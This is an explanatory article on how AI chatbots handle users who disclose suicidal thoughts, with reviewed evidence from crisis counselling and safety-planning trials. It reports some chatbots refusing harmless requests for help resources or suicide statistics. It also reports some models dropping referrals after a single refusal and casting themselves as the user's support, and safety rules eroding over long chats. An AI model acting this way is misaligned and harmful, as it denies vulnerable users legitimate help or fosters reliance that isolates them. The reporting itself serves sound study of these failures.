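# Should AI assistants strengthen a suicidal user's reasons for living, or only hand the person to a human?

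## The choice an assistant faces when a user is in crisis

People use general-purpose AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for homework, code and recipes, and some also write to them about wanting to die. These assistants were not built for therapy or companionship, and nobody designed them mainly with suicidal users in mind, but their developers still have to decide how they will reply. An assistant can give the person a way to reach human help and stop there, or it can also keep talking with them about the crisis and about the relationships, plans and beliefs that might make life worth continuing.

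In early 2026, AI companies had no common standard for this choice. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) wrote in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, that each company was working out its answer largely alone, and that legal caution and competition limited what the companies told one another.

### Three replies to one message

Suppose someone writes to an assistant late one evening: "I keep thinking everyone would be better off without me. I'm not planning anything. I just wish I could stop existing for a while. My sister keeps calling and I don't pick up."

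Under a route-only policy, the assistant might answer: "I'm sorry you're feeling this way. I can't help with this, but trained people can. You can call or text 988 at any hour." If the person writes back about the crisis, the assistant gives much the same answer.

Under a policy of active engagement, the assistant talks with the user about the crisis. For example, it might reply, "That sounds like a lot to carry alone. When you wish you could stop existing, do you also think about ending your life? And what is your sister like, when things are good between you?" This reply includes no phone number or suggestion to contact anyone.

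Under a combined policy, the assistant keeps talking with the person while helping them reach other people. It might say, "That sounds like a lot to carry alone. Do you also think about ending your life? If you do, or if tonight gets worse, you can call or text 988 to reach a trained person straight away. Is your sister someone you'd feel safe talking to? We could write her a short text together."

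The person describes suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of ending one's life, which can range from a passing wish to a definite plan. Clinicians most often grade it with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) used that scale to write test messages at three levels: passive ideation (a wish to be dead or not to wake up), active ideation (thoughts of killing oneself) and intent (active thoughts with some intention of acting on them). The invented message seems to belong at the passive end, but four sentences are too few to be sure, which is why two of the replies ask directly about suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that people also move along this range in both directions, sometimes within a single conversation. A judgement that was right at the start of a chat may therefore be wrong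 twenty minutes later.

The message also contains a risk factor and a possible protective factor. A risk factor is something associated with a higher chance of suicide, such as isolation, a recent loss or, strongest of all, a previous attempt. Feeling like a burden to others is another. According to the interpersonal theory of suicide, this feeling and a sense of not belonging can together produce the desire to die. *Risk and Protective Factors for Suicide*, from the US public health agency CDC, describes protective factors as "characteristics that may decrease the likelihood that a person will attempt suicide". They include close relationships, a sense of purpose and access to care. Reasons for living, the beliefs and attachments that a person gives for staying alive, are one kind of protective factor, and the CDC lists family, friends and pets as examples.

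A sister who keeps calling may be a protective factor against suicide. Someone can have protective factors and risk factors at the same time, so a person with depression and a recent loss can still have strong ties that offer protection. But a chatbot may not lower the risk by bringing up the sister. Researchers find protective factors mostly by comparing groups of people, which doesn't show whether a conversation can strengthen one.

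Two of the replies include the number of a crisis line, where people in distress can immediately talk or write to a trained person. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, describes 988 as the national suicide and mental health crisis hotline. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT refers people to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and an international directory of helplines elsewhere.

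A handoff moves someone from the assistant to a human who can help. A cold handoff gives only the contact, as the route-only reply does. A warm handoff helps the person make the connection. In a clinic, one professional usually brings the patient directly to another. Assistants have had little comparable. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected a user at risk of self-harm directly to a human supporter. The combined reply's handoff is about as warm as it can get when the assistant and the user write the text to the sister together. As in this case, a handoff need not lead to a professional.

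### How many people are involved

Most writers use a figure from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimates that around 0.15% of the people active on ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is the 1.2 million people a week reported in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

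The user base has grown since. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the same rate to 900 million users and got more than 1.35 million people. At the end of July 2026, CTV News reported that OpenAI had announced passing one billion active users. At the same rate, one billion weekly users would include 1.5 million people showing these signs, though "active users" in the announcement may not mean weekly users of ChatGPT. It is also unclear whether the rate held. OpenAI's next detailed account of its work on such conversations, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), called the cases rare and gave no new percentage.

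Even the original number is soft, and OpenAI said that it might change materially as its methods improved. The trouble lies in measuring anything this uncommon. Imagine a million users of whom 1,500 really are planning suicide or intend it. A detector that wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the others would add almost 1,000 people to the count. (These error rates are made up for the illustration; OpenAI's own explanation was that it has to accept some false alarms in order to catch a useful share of the real cases.)

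But the 0.15% covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it would probably not include the person in the example above, who has no plan. The number of users with some form of suicidal ideation must be larger, perhaps much larger, and the estimate covers only one company's product. Even more people use chatbots for emotional support. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 13 to 17 million adults in the United States alone.

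These figures show that a small change in the standard reply reaches a very large number of people at a bad moment in their lives. They don't show that chatbots make people suicidal, since any product with hundreds of millions of users will receive messages from suicidal people.

### Disclosing distress and asking for harmful help

A person in crisis sometimes asks an assistant for something that would make an attempt easier or more dangerous, such as instructions. Nearly all sides agree that the assistant should refuse this kind of request, which is different from telling the assistant about the distress. OpenAI says its safety work aims both to avoid facilitating harmful acts and to help calm the situation and guide the person to real-world support. An assistant can do both by refusing the dangerous part of a message while still responding to the person who sent it, and OpenAI's May 2026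 account describes a training approach with that purpose.

People who want assistants to keep talking accept the same limit. In Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker who specialises in helping suicidal people, writes that she would rather people talked with ChatGPT than with nobody, "but only if" its makers can train it not to enable, assist or encourage suicide. She argues that, besides not giving instructions, a chatbot should not glamorise taking one's life or confirm a person's belief that life isn't worth living. So serious defenders of active engagement do not want an assistant to agree with whatever the person says.

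Companies' AI assistants have sometimes treated a search for help like a dangerous request. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which ChatGPT declined to answer a question about the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts. Gemini refused a factual question about how many people in the United States die by suicide each year.

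The opposite mistake is to miss the danger because the person never states it outright. Axios' *Chatbots still pose mental health risks* (2026) reported on research by the company Mpathic, which found that leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or built up over a long conversation.

### What else, for whom and for how long

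Harmful requests aside, the dispute over whether general-purpose assistants should mention human help is nearly over. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations, each of which opened with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. The chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of them they did so in the first reply. Almost all of those replies named a specific resource, and nearly three quarters also asked about the user's safety, which goes beyond giving a phone number.

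The chatbots parted ways when the simulated user said no. Its first refusal was "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you" or something close to it, and it went on refusing, up to ten times, for as long as the chatbot kept recommending help. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the recommendation at once, holding out for an average of 0.01 refusals. Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 9.94. In one conversation Claude Opus 5 began with crisis line numbers, and after a single refusal it replied, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." The reply also included a question about whether the user was safe, but it no longer mentioned anyone else who could help. In the terms used above, a combined reply had turned into active engagement alone within one exchange. A policy, then, has to cover a whole conversation, and a test of first replies would have missed most of the difference between these models. (The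 researchers ran them without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add, so what a user sees on a phone could differ.)

This choice is fairly new. Around early 2025 the psychiatrist John Torous told Hepburn, in *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, that a chatbot facing someone in crisis usually replied, in effect, "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else." Makers of companion apps sometimes preferred to have the companion keep talking to the user. Hepburn recounts a 2024 interview in which Alex Cardinell, founder of the companion app Nomi, said that when a user expressed thoughts of self-harm, the companion should stay in character and decide for itself what would help. His interviewer found this absurd.

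Company policies differ most on what an assistant may do besides refer the person to help. Saltz and Leibowicz compared policies published as of February 2026 and found that most companies agreed on providing crisis resources. OpenAI's materials also described validating the person's feelings and offering grounding exercises, which calm panic by directing attention to things one can see, touch and hear. Google's materials described redirecting the person to crisis resources without continuing the conversation.

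Users' accounts show a similar range of replies. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of posts in which people with suicidal ideation and other mental health concerns discuss chatbot support, has separate categories for replies that refer the person to experts, point to friends or peer groups, or encourage the person to keep talking to the chatbot. The last category includes both offers to continue the conversation and replies that discourage seeking help elsewhere, which defenders of active engagement would want to separate.

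The question of who should get this further support arises most sharply over age. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was launching a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds with tighter restrictions on content about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI also lets parents receive notifications when a teenager's linked account shows signs of possible self-harm. The company has favoured more freedom for adults. Severity matters too, since a reply that suits a passing wish to disappear could be badly wrong for someone who intends to act tonight. Some people will not accept a handoff because they have had bad experiences with crisis services, or fear that a call will end with the police or an involuntary hospital stay. Others simply prefer talking to AI, which Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists among the unsolved problems.

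How long the support should last is the least settled question. An assistant might talk with someone for ten minutes while they work up the courage to ring a sister, or every night for several months. The longer case raises concern about emotional reliance, which means leaning on an assistant for support to the detriment of other relationships or duties. Nepal and colleagues found that the chatbots that stopped recommending outside help soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. They add that nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

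### Who leans which way

Some of the firmest sceptics are clinicians. The psychiatrist Allen Frances, quoted by Freedenthal, says that chatbots "should be contraindicated for suicidal patients". Several researchers favour combining support with referral. Kaveladze and colleagues, some of whom work for Microsoft or for the suicide-prevention training company LivingWorks, would model the assistant on community helpers, such as teachers trained to notice suicide risk and connect people to care. Amid lawsuits over users' deaths, companies have adopted policies that range from redirecting the user to something close to combining support with referral. Legislators have concentrated on referral. For example, California has required companion chatbots since January 2026 to refer users who express suicidal ideation to crisis services. According to Nepal and colleagues, however, current laws do not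 specify what a chatbot should do when the user declines.

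## How human counsellors strengthen reasons for living, and what trials show

Crisis counsellors have worked roughly as a combined policy describes for decades. Psychologists have theories about why talking with a suicidal person about staying alive might help, and researchers have tested parts of the approach in trials. Those trials involved human counsellors, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI assistants.

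### Why reasons for living might matter

In 1983 the psychologist Marsha Linehan and her colleagues took up a question that suicide researchers had mostly neglected: if you thought of killing yourself, what would stop you? From people's answers they built the Reasons for Living Inventory, a questionnaire of 48 statements that people rate by importance. The statements fall into six groups: belief in one's ability to survive and cope, responsibility to family, concern for one's children, fear of suicide, fear of social disapproval, and moral objections. Linehan's reasons for living therefore include many that nobody would call joys, such as dread of what the neighbours would say.

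Suicidal people tend to give reasons for living less weight. *Meaning of life as a resource for coping with psychological crisis* found that non-suicidal patients scored higher than suicidal ones on coping, responsibility for family and children, and moral reasons. Patients who found their lives more meaningful also reported more reasons for living. Comparisons like this can't show which came first. Strong reasons may keep people from becoming suicidal, but severe depression can also take away reasons a person had a month earlier.

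The interpersonal theory of suicide, which Thomas Joiner proposed in 2005 and Kimberly Van Orden and colleagues set out more fully in 2010, offers one account of how relationships protect people. One of its two central states is not belonging, which means feeling cut off from family, friends or any group that matters. The other is feeling like a burden, which means believing that one's death would be worth more to other people than one's life. *Cultural attributes of suicidal ideation among older immigrants* explains that the desire to die develops only after a person has held both in mind for long enough. A fatal attempt also requires a capability that people acquire as painful or frightening experiences wear down their fear, according to *First- and Second-Generation Psychological Theories of Suicidal Behaviour*.

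The person in the earlier example thinks everyone would be better off without them and doesn't pick up when their sister calls. On this theory, they have two problems, feeling cut off from others and feeling like a burden. Hearing that their sister loves them may help with the first but not the second, since people can feel loved and still believe they are ruining the lives of those who love them. Some evidence suggests that feeling like a burden is the more serious problem. *Childhood trauma and suicidal behavior risk* found that each feeling was associated with higher risk when analysed separately, but only feeling like a burden remained so when both were included in one model. The study measured everything at a single point in time, so it can't show that feeling like a burden caused the higher risk.

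Reasons for living are still a poor test of who is in danger. In 2017 Joseph Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies from fifty years of research and found that single factors predicted later suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance. This is partly because attempts are rare. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1 in 1,000 people with close ties attempts suicide in a given month and that isolation doubles the rate. Then 998 of every 1,000 isolated people make no attempt that month, while some people with close ties do. A counsellor who hears "I couldn't do that to my sister" can use that in the conversation but can't conclude that the caller is safe.

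Franklin's result is about prediction, though, and a factor that predicts poorly can still be worth changing. It takes an experiment to find out whether changing it helps.

### Inside a crisis-line call

Training varies between centres, but calls to a line such as 988 tend to follow the same stages. The counsellor asks what has been happening and listens for a while. If the caller hasn't mentioned suicide outright, the counsellor asks about it in plain words. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed the research in 2014 and found no sign that asking makes people more suicidal.

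If a caller says they are thinking about suicide, the counsellor tries to work out how serious the danger is. In 2007 Joiner and colleagues described a standard for this on the US national line. It covers the desire to die, the intention to act, the capability to act, and "buffers", which pull the caller towards life. A buffer might be somebody else in the house, a plan for next month, a religious belief, or mixed feelings about dying. Asking about buffers, with a question like "What stopped you last night?", helps the counsellor judge the risk and gets the caller talking about what they would stay alive for.

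Then the counsellor and the caller plan the next few hours together. The caller might agree to text the sister, stay in the living room with the television on, and ring back if the thoughts get stronger. Some centres offer to call again a day or so later. When the danger is immediate and the caller will not agree to anything, the counsellor can send emergency services.

Counsellors rely mainly on talking, even with the callers in most danger. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2016) studied 491 reports that counsellors at eight US centres wrote about callers they judged to be at imminent risk. The counsellor got the caller to work with them on staying safe in about three quarters of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter. The reports are the counsellors' own accounts and don't show what happened to the callers afterwards.

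An earlier study by Gould's group (2013) bears more directly on reasons for living. The researchers randomised the order in which centres in the national network received ASIST, a suicide intervention course from LivingWorks that community helpers also take. Monitors listened to 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal people at 17 centres. Callers who spoke to an ASIST-trained counsellor were more likely to seem less depressed, less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful by the end of the call. The training changed little of what counsellors did, but callers improved more when counsellors explored their reasons for living and discussed friends or relatives who could help.

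That last finding is encouraging, but it is the weakest part of the study because the researchers randomised the training, not the conversations about reasons for living. It is easier to ask what someone has to live for once they have begun to calm down, so callers' improvement may partly explain why counsellors asked. The monitors also judged how callers sounded at the end of the call, which doesn't show whether any of them later attempted suicide.

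### The six steps of a safety plan

A crisis call ends with an improvised plan for the night. The psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown designed a more durable version, which a clinician and a patient write together, as far as possible in the patient's own words. The person with the sister might end up with something like this:

| Step | What the person writes down | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
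| Warning signs | Thoughts, moods or habits that mean a crisis is starting | "I stop answering my sister" |
| Coping alone | Things that help without anyone else being there | "Shower, then the radio" |
| Company and places | People and settings that take the mind off the crisis | "The café by the station" |
| People to ask for help | Those the person could tell about the crisis | "My sister. Sam, if she's at work" |
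| Professional help | A clinician, a crisis line, an emergency department | "988" |
| Safer surroundings | Ways to put distance between the person and anything dangerous | "Ask my sister to help with this on Saturday" |

The list is ordered so that the person starts with what they can do alone and moves down if that doesn't work. In serious danger, they should go straight to the people who can help. For each entry, a good clinician asks how likely the person is to do it and what might get in the way. "Call my sister" is a poor entry for someone who hasn't replied to her in two weeks, unless the clinician also helps them work out what to say.

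Many printed copies of the form end with a line for what matters most to the person and is worth living for. That line is not one of the six steps, and a clinician can complete a sound plan without discussing reasons for living.

Safety plans have largely replaced the "contract for safety", in which the patient promises not to attempt suicide but gets no guidance on what to do instead. According to *Safety Planning*, a review of practice at hospital discharge, there is no evidence that such contracts reduce suicidal behaviour, and some patients may hide their suicidal thoughts for fear of disappointing the clinician.

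### Drawing a reason out of someone

Counsellors who talk about reasons for living usually try to get the person to name their own. Suggesting a few would be quicker, but it carries a risk that a hypothetical call can illustrate.

Suppose the person with the sister rings a crisis line and says that everyone would be better off without them. The counsellor replies that this isn't true, that the sister obviously loves them, and that she would never get over losing them. That may all be right, but the caller already believes they are bad for their sister, and now a stranger has told them that her happiness depends on them. "I know," the caller says. "I'm already making her miserable." The counsellor meant to offer a reason for living but has made the caller feel more guilty.

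Another counsellor picks up on the caller's earlier mention of their sister's phone calls. "You said she keeps calling. What goes through your mind when you see her name?" The caller says they feel guilty, then, after a pause, that she probably wants to talk about the dog. The counsellor asks about the dog and learns that the sisters used to walk him together on Sundays and that he once ate a whole birthday cake. The counsellor says, "Tell me about the cake," and later, "It sounds as if part of you misses those Sundays." If the caller agrees, the counsellor can ask whether Sundays should go on the plan, and whether the sister might be free this week.

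Guilt came up in both calls. In the second, the counsellor didn't argue with it or add to it, and the caller arrived at a small, specific reason for living that they had no cause to dispute. Counsellors who practise motivational interviewing, a style that began in addiction treatment, explain the difference by pointing out that most suicidal people feel some wish to live and some wish to die. If the counsellor argues for living, the caller is left to argue for dying, and people tend to believe what they hear themselves say.

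In *Effect of crisis response planning vs. contracts for safety on suicide risk*, Bryan, Mintz and colleagues (2017) used a similar technique with suicidal soldiers. The therapist and soldier first identified what was worth living for, then the therapist asked the soldier to "tell me a story about these reasons for living". A story needs details, which someone who is only being polite will struggle to produce.

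Some people say they have no reasons for living. A counsellor can then ask what used to matter to them, or what made them call tonight, and can wait through a silence. If the counsellor supplies a reason instead, the caller may learn to agree just to end the discussion, much as a safety contract can teach a patient to hide the truth. The trials described below didn't compare drawing reasons out with supplying them, so the preference for drawing them out rests on theory and clinical experience, which seem persuasive here.

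### Trials of safety plans

In the best-known study of the safety plan, Stanley and colleagues (2018) followed 1,640 suicidal patients from emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Five departments gave patients a safety plan and phoned them after they went home, while four gave usual care. Over six months, about 3.0% of patients who had the plan and the calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of those who had usual care. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* reports that patients who had the plan and the calls were about 45% less likely to engage in suicidal behaviour and roughly twice as likely to attend an outpatient mental health visit.

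In absolute terms that is a little over two people in every hundred, which is a lot for such a cheap programme. But the researchers compared different hospitals and did not assign patients at random, although *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* calls the study a randomised trial. The hospitals that adopted the programme may have differed in other ways. Patients also got the plan and the calls together, so we can't tell from this study how much the plan would have done alone. Bryan and colleagues, describing early data from the same programme, report that the calls came weekly until the patient started outpatient care, averaging 3.7 per patient.

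Pooled results for adults also favour safety planning. A 2021 meta-analysis by Nuij and colleagues, cited in the article on youth safety planning, found a relative risk of suicidal behaviour of 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.80). In groups of equal size, about 57 people with a plan would show suicidal behaviour for every 100 who did so without one. The same analysis found no clear effect on suicidal thoughts, according to National Elf Service, a website that summarises mental health research, but only three studies with 283 people had measured them. If both results hold, a plan may help people get through a crisis without strengthening their wish to live.

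The results for young people are worse. Albaum, Irwin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*, found only five studies of safety planning on its own, and it was not associated with fewer attempts, less suicidal ideation or fewer returns to hospital. These studies had a moderate to high risk of bias, so they don't prove that plans fail children, but the success with adults can't be assumed to extend to young people. Poor execution may be part of the explanation. Hannah Harp, commenting on the review for clinicians, describes plans that an eight-year-old had signed, or that a hospital had written in a language the parents couldn't read.

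### The closest test of reasons for living

Bryan and colleagues ran the trial that comes closest to testing a conversation about reasons for living on its own. They recruited 97 US Army soldiers who had come to clinics at Fort Carson, Colorado, for an emergency mental health appointment. All had thought about suicide in the past week or had ever attempted it.

Every soldier received a risk assessment, a sympathetic hearing, the numbers of crisis services, and a referral with a follow-up appointment. A computer then assigned each soldier to one of three groups. The therapist asked soldiers in the first group for a contract for safety. The second group made a crisis response plan, which is similar to a safety plan, by writing their warning signs, coping steps and supportive people on an index card. The third group made the same plan, talked about their reasons for living, and wrote those on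 the back of the card.

Over the next six months, five of the 32 soldiers with a contract attempted suicide, compared with one of the 32 with a standard plan and two of the 33 with a plan who had also discussed their reasons for living. One of those two died. Taking both kinds of plan together, the researchers estimated that a plan cut the rate of attempts by 76% compared with a contract, with a confidence interval from 4% to 94%. After they adjusted for the severity of each soldier's suicidal thoughts at the start, the interval also included no benefit.

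Eight attempts are very few to draw conclusions from, especially since 25 of the 97 soldiers dropped out of the follow-up. If the contracts used in the comparison group do harm, as some clinicians suspect, part of the plan's apparent benefit may come from avoiding that harm.

The trial provides almost no evidence on whether the extra discussion of reasons for living prevents some suicide attempts, makes no difference or even does harm. There was one attempt in one plan group and two in the other. The researchers had calculated that they needed 360 soldiers for a good chance of detecting a halving of attempts between those groups, but they had to give up that target after an administrative closure halted recruitment for a year. Suicidal thoughts didn't fall significantly faster with the extra discussion either.

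The results for the soldiers' moods were somewhat better. In a second paper on the trial, *Effect of Crisis Response Planning on Patient Mood and Clinician Decision Making* (2017), Bryan's team reported how the soldiers rated their feelings from 0 to 100 just before and just after the session. Hope rose by about 16 points among those who discussed their reasons for living, compared with 9 for the standard plan and 6 for the contract. Calm also rose more in that group, and the feeling of being a burden fell by about 15 points, compared with 9 in each of the other groups.

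The change in how much soldiers felt like a burden is interesting because this feeling is one of the two states in the interpersonal theory. It is also evidence against the fear that talking about loved ones must increase guilt. The soldiers in this trial named the reasons themselves, which may explain the change. But the urge to kill oneself fell by 5 points with or without the discussion, and soldiers in the third group already felt like less of a burden than the others at the start.

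The conversation may have influenced clinicians too. Clinicians decided whether to admit each soldier to a psychiatric ward without knowing which session the soldier had received. They admitted one soldier from the third group, compared with five from the standard plan group and six from the contract group. Yet they rated the three groups as equally likely to attempt suicide one day. Perhaps soldiers who had just talked about a daughter or a dog came across differently in a way the rating scale missed. Fewer admissions are good only if the soldiers who weren't admitted didn't need to be, and we can't tell that from the trial.

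*Comparison of crisis response planning and treatment as usual* (2024) is the protocol for a further trial, in a US military hospital. It compares the whole plan with usual care, so it won't isolate the effect of the part about reasons for living. A 2026 review of 24 studies, *Are Suicide Prevention Interventions Effective for Current and Ex‐Serving Military Personnel?*, found no significant overall effect on suicidal thoughts or behaviour, though programmes of care management, follow-up or monitoring did better on suicide attempts than behavioural ones. The review's findings are a reason not to rely too heavily on the results from 97 soldiers in Colorado.

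### Letters that ask for nothing

In the 1970s the Californian psychiatrist Jerome Motto began sending short letters to people who had left hospital after a suicidal crisis, and his programme produced one of the most striking results in suicide prevention. According to National Elf Service's *Brief interventions after suicide attempts*, a typical letter read, "We hope things are going well for you." The letters offered no treatment or plan, didn't discuss reasons for living, and asked for no reply. Motto later said that letters he had received as a soldier in the Second World War had partly inspired the idea.

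Motto and Alan Bostrom published the long-term results in 2001. They had randomly divided 843 patients who had turned down further care into a group that got letters several times a year for five years and a group that got none. Fewer people in the letter group died by suicide. The difference was statistically significant for the first two years, then shrank, and was gone by the fourteenth. Unlike most studies in this field, the trial measured deaths. Its patients were also rather like the users who tell an assistant that they don't want to call anyone.

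Later programmes added more structure. Homan, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt*, combined trials of short therapies, phone calls, postcards and safety plans for adults who had attempted suicide. Bluewin's *A single conversation can prevent suicide attempts* reports that these programmes reduced the risk of another attempt by 28%, across 33 studies and about 9,550 people. Its headline slightly overstates the result, since the programmes ran from one to twelve sessions and most had three to five.

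According to National Elf Service's account of the review, the reviewers had moderate confidence in the result for repeat attempts. Suicidal thoughts also declined at first, but that effect didn't last. The programmes may have helped people reach mental health services, though the evidence for this was weak and not statistically significant. Short therapies had the strongest support, while studies of letters and calls were too few or too varied to support firm conclusions. The type of programme did not explain why results differed between trials.

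### Which part does the work

Most of these programmes combine several ingredients, so it is hard to tell which ones help. *A systematic review of existing brief interventions for youth following suicide attempt* found follow-up contact in 10 of 16 programmes and safety planning in 9. Some of the follow-up letters reminded young people of the reasons for living they had named earlier, so they combined human contact with a reason to stay alive.

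A recent analysis suggests that telling the story of a suicidal crisis may be one of the parts of therapy that helps. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy With and Without Narrative Assessment and Suicide Attempts* (Janssen, Mérelle and colleagues, 2025) sorted 23 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy by whether the therapist began with a "narrative assessment", in which the patient tells the story of the recent moment when they came closest to suicide. Therapist and patient then go through the events, thoughts and feelings that led up to that moment, including anything that delayed or eased the crisis. Patients may bring up their own reasons for living as they discuss what delayed or eased it.

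In the 14 trials with a narrative assessment, patients in therapy had about a third fewer attempts than the comparison groups (relative risk 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.87). In the nine trials without one, the relative risk was 1.17, but the interval (0.63 to 2.20) includes both a substantial benefit and a doubling of risk. The patients also differed: those in the first set averaged 27 years of age and came mostly from hospital wards and emergency departments, while those in the second averaged 18 and came more often from outpatient clinics and schools. Janssen and colleagues say that only a head-to-head trial could show that the narrative assessment causes the difference in results.

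The evidence for safety plans in adults is decent, but it is strongest where somebody also keeps in touch with the person. The 2026 review *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* similarly concludes that plans appeared to work better within a wider programme of calls, messages and coordinated referrals than alone. Motto's letters suggest that contact by itself can help, at least for a while.

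Discussing reasons for living has the least evidence behind it as a separate ingredient. It seems to lift hope, and crisis-line calls go better when counsellors include it, but none of these trials has shown that adding it prevents attempts. Janssen and colleagues note that the Collaborative Assessment and Management of Suicidality, an established method for treating suicidal patients, reduces suicidal thoughts and hopelessness but has not reduced attempts compared with other care. So an assistant that left users more hopeful at the end of a chat would have done something worthwhile, but would not necessarily have made them safer.

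In her National Elf Service account of the Homan review, Laura Hemming asks whether these programmes work through their content or because people know that somebody has not forgotten them. The answer matters a great deal for AI assistants.

### What might carry over to an assistant

If most of the benefit comes from the content of these conversations, an AI assistant could probably provide much of it. An assistant can ask what stopped someone last night, ask about the dog instead of listing reasons to live, and help the person write the six short entries of a safety plan in their own words. The framework for mental health apps described above already turns parts of the safety plan into criteria, such as whether an app lets users add personal contacts and offers coping skills as well as a hotline number. These criteria are a sensible way to judge an app's design, but meeting them doesn't show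 that the app prevents suicide attempts.

If people benefit mainly because another person remembers them, an assistant can't help as much. Motto's patients knew that somebody had thought to write. The veterans got calls from staff who knew about their crisis and could refer to their plan. A company could easily program an assistant to send a kind message every few months, but the trial of letters doesn't show what such a message would mean to someone who knows that no one wrote it. An assistant might do more good by helping the person answer the sister who has been calling to check on them.

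Clinicians in these trials also had support from colleagues. Bryan's therapists were clinical social workers whose supervisors reviewed their recorded sessions every week, and each soldier saw another clinician before going home. If a soldier's mood had suddenly worsened while he was talking about his family, someone in the room could have noticed and acted.

The trials provide little evidence about either pure policy. No group in Bryan's trial received a conversation about reasons for living without a referral, so the results can't justify active engagement that leaves other people out. No group received only a phone number, either. Even the soldiers given a contract had a therapist who listened to them and booked their next appointment, a much warmer handoff than a route-only reply. The results fit a combined policy best, because the programmes that helped adults mostly added something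 personal and practical to a connection with care. The trials can't show how much of the benefit would remain if software replaced the counsellor. When the University of Zurich announced Homan's review, it listed the role of digital formats among the questions that researchers still have to answer.

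## How a handoff to a human works and where people drop out

A handoff to a crisis line helps someone only if several steps succeed. The assistant has to detect the danger and show a contact that works where the person lives. The person has to decide to use it, and somebody has to answer. The conversation then has to help, and many people need further care afterward. Researchers have mostly measured one step at a time, so the rates below come from different services, countries and years.

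### Noticing the danger

Few published figures show how many people in crisis a detection system misses. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports one for Koko, an app whose mostly young users post about stressful situations and help one another see them differently. Koko's classifiers, programs that sort posts into "crisis" and "not crisis", missed 36% of the posts that trained people had labelled as a possible crisis. Nine in ten of the posts the classifiers flagged had that label.

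That was in 2017, and current models interpret text far better. Those that Nepal and colleagues tested never missed an open disclosure. Mpathic's research found that hints are harder to catch. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes the company's method, in which clinicians write scenarios with both open and subtle signs of risk, and psychologists act them out in long conversations with the chatbot. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged a problem with long conversations themselves, in which ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that broke its safety rules.

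False alarms also happen, but they can be hard to tell from a user's reluctance to accept help they may need. About a third of the Koko users whose posts the classifiers flagged said they weren't in crisis, and nearly half of those said they had been writing about somebody else. But among the users who called the alarm a mistake and answered a later survey, 41% said they had gone on to use a crisis service.

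### A number that works

Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes a banner that appears when a detection system separate from Claude flags a conversation. The banner offers helplines for the user's location and a link to a digital safety plan. If the user dismisses it, it stays hidden for about two hours. The helplines come from ThroughLine, which checks and maintains a worldwide directory of them. The safety plan comes from Koko, now a nonprofit, and takes about five minutes to fill in.

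Without a maintained directory, a chatbot can easily give someone a number they can't use. For *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers* (The Verge, December 2025), Robert Hart, who was in London, told a range of chatbots that he was struggling and thinking of hurting himself, and asked for a crisis line number. Of the eleven products he describes, only ChatGPT and Gemini gave him correct local numbers straight away. Claude, Character.AI and DeepSeek pointed him to American lines, though some added a few international numbers or asked where he was. Grok declined to engage but named an international association. Meta AI refused repeatedly, and when Hart took out the mention of self-harm, it offered resources in Florida. Meta called this a technical glitch and fixed it. Replika, a companion app, ignored the disclosure and chatted about its own name.

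One reporter's test can't give a failure rate, and companies have changed their products since, but other tests found that the mistake was common. Researchers at Wroclaw Medical University took part in a study of 29 chatbots, which according to Scienceline included 24 intended for mental health care. The university's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that most gave American hotline numbers at first, and that only just over half gave the right one even after the researchers told them the location. Futurism found that Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, often gave wrong numbers too.

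An outdated number may be less harmful than a foreign one. A writer for Crisis Now found that ChatGPT's voice mode gave the number the US lifeline used before 2022, while the text version gave 988. The old number still works, so a caller would have got through, but someone in London who dials 988 won't. Clinicians told Hart that a person in acute distress may not have the energy to look for another number, or may take the failure as one more sign that nothing helps. Several of the companies could have avoided the error, since Claude and Meta AI both identified Hart's location when he asked.

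### Deciding to use it

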